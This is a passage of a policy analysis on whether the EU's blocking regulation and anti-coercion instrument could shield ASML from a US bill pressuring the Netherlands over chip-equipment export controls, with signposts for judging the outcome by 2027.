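The EU has two legal instruments against foreign pressure. The older one, the 1996 blocking regulation, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws on its list. After Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU added the restored American sanctions on Iran to that list (Kneppelhout, *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure*, 2021). The EU could also add the MATCH Act.

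A European ban on complying with American export controls would probably make ASML's position worse. It would strengthen the case of a Chinese customer that sued ASML in a European court for obeying the American law, and it would not supply any parts that the United States withheld. It would also add European penalties to the American and Chinese ones that ASML might already face. Most large European companies left Iran despite the EU regulation against complying with American sanctions, because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one.

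The newer anti-coercion instrument is aimed at the foreign government. The European Commission investigates whether a country is using trade or investment measures to force a policy change on the EU or one of its members. If at least 55% of member states agree that it is, the EU can respond with higher tariffs, import or export licences, and limits on services and public contracts, according to Quartz's *The EU is wielding a new weapon in its trade battle*. The MATCH Act seems to fit this description of coercion well, since it threatens trade restrictions if the Netherlands doesn't change its law by a deadline.

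No single government can veto a response, but the Netherlands cannot start one alone, and the procedure takes months. Countermeasures would hurt the United States but would not suspend the Act or exempt ASML from it. The most damaging one, a limit on scanner exports to the United States, would further reduce ASML's sales.

The EU's record suggests that it would use its anti-coercion instrument mainly to bargain. In July 2025 it approved countermeasures on about €93 billion of trade with the United States, and member states seriously considered using the instrument as well, according to Mondaq's *EU Adopts The Largest Ever Trade Countermeasures Against The U.S*. The two sides then reached a trade deal, which they are still carrying out.

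France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said after the November meeting that the EU would "have a response" if the Act hurt European companies, but that France would not "react impulsively". France is also asking Washington to exempt its wine from tariffs. Member states that want other things from the United States may hesitate to use their leverage on ASML's behalf.

### What to watch within a year

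If Congress passes the Act in December 2026 with the House's deadline, allies will have until about August 2027, or October with an extension. The speed of the 2023 controls suggests that eight months is just enough. The Senate's deadline of five months would probably be too short without its extension.

The sponsors will have good evidence that pressure works if the Netherlands and Japan adopt controls on repairs and older scanners before the deadline and still enforce them in December 2027. The evidence would be stronger if officials from all three countries were also cooperating on new controls, because that would show that the pressure had not damaged the relationship.

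A missed deadline followed by an EU coercion investigation would support the Dutch view. So would a Dutch refusal to control a new machine that the two governments would otherwise have agreed to control. Dutch or Japanese officials might also share less intelligence, but outsiders would probably not find out within a year.

The most likely outcome may be that ASML applies for American licences while Dutch law stays as it is. Washington would then control the company's Chinese business without having persuaded the Dutch government, but only for as long as ASML needed American technology.

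If the Act fails, the Dutch claim about voluntary cooperation can be tested fairly. The claim would gain support if the Dutch license repairs in advanced Chinese fabs more strictly by the end of 2027, or if the EU adopts a bloc-wide control on the older immersion scanners. If nothing changes and Chinese fabs keep buying and repairing the same machines, the sponsors will have a much stronger case for reintroducing the bill. A Dutch concession would still be ambiguous evidence, because The Hague might make it to keep Congress from trying again.
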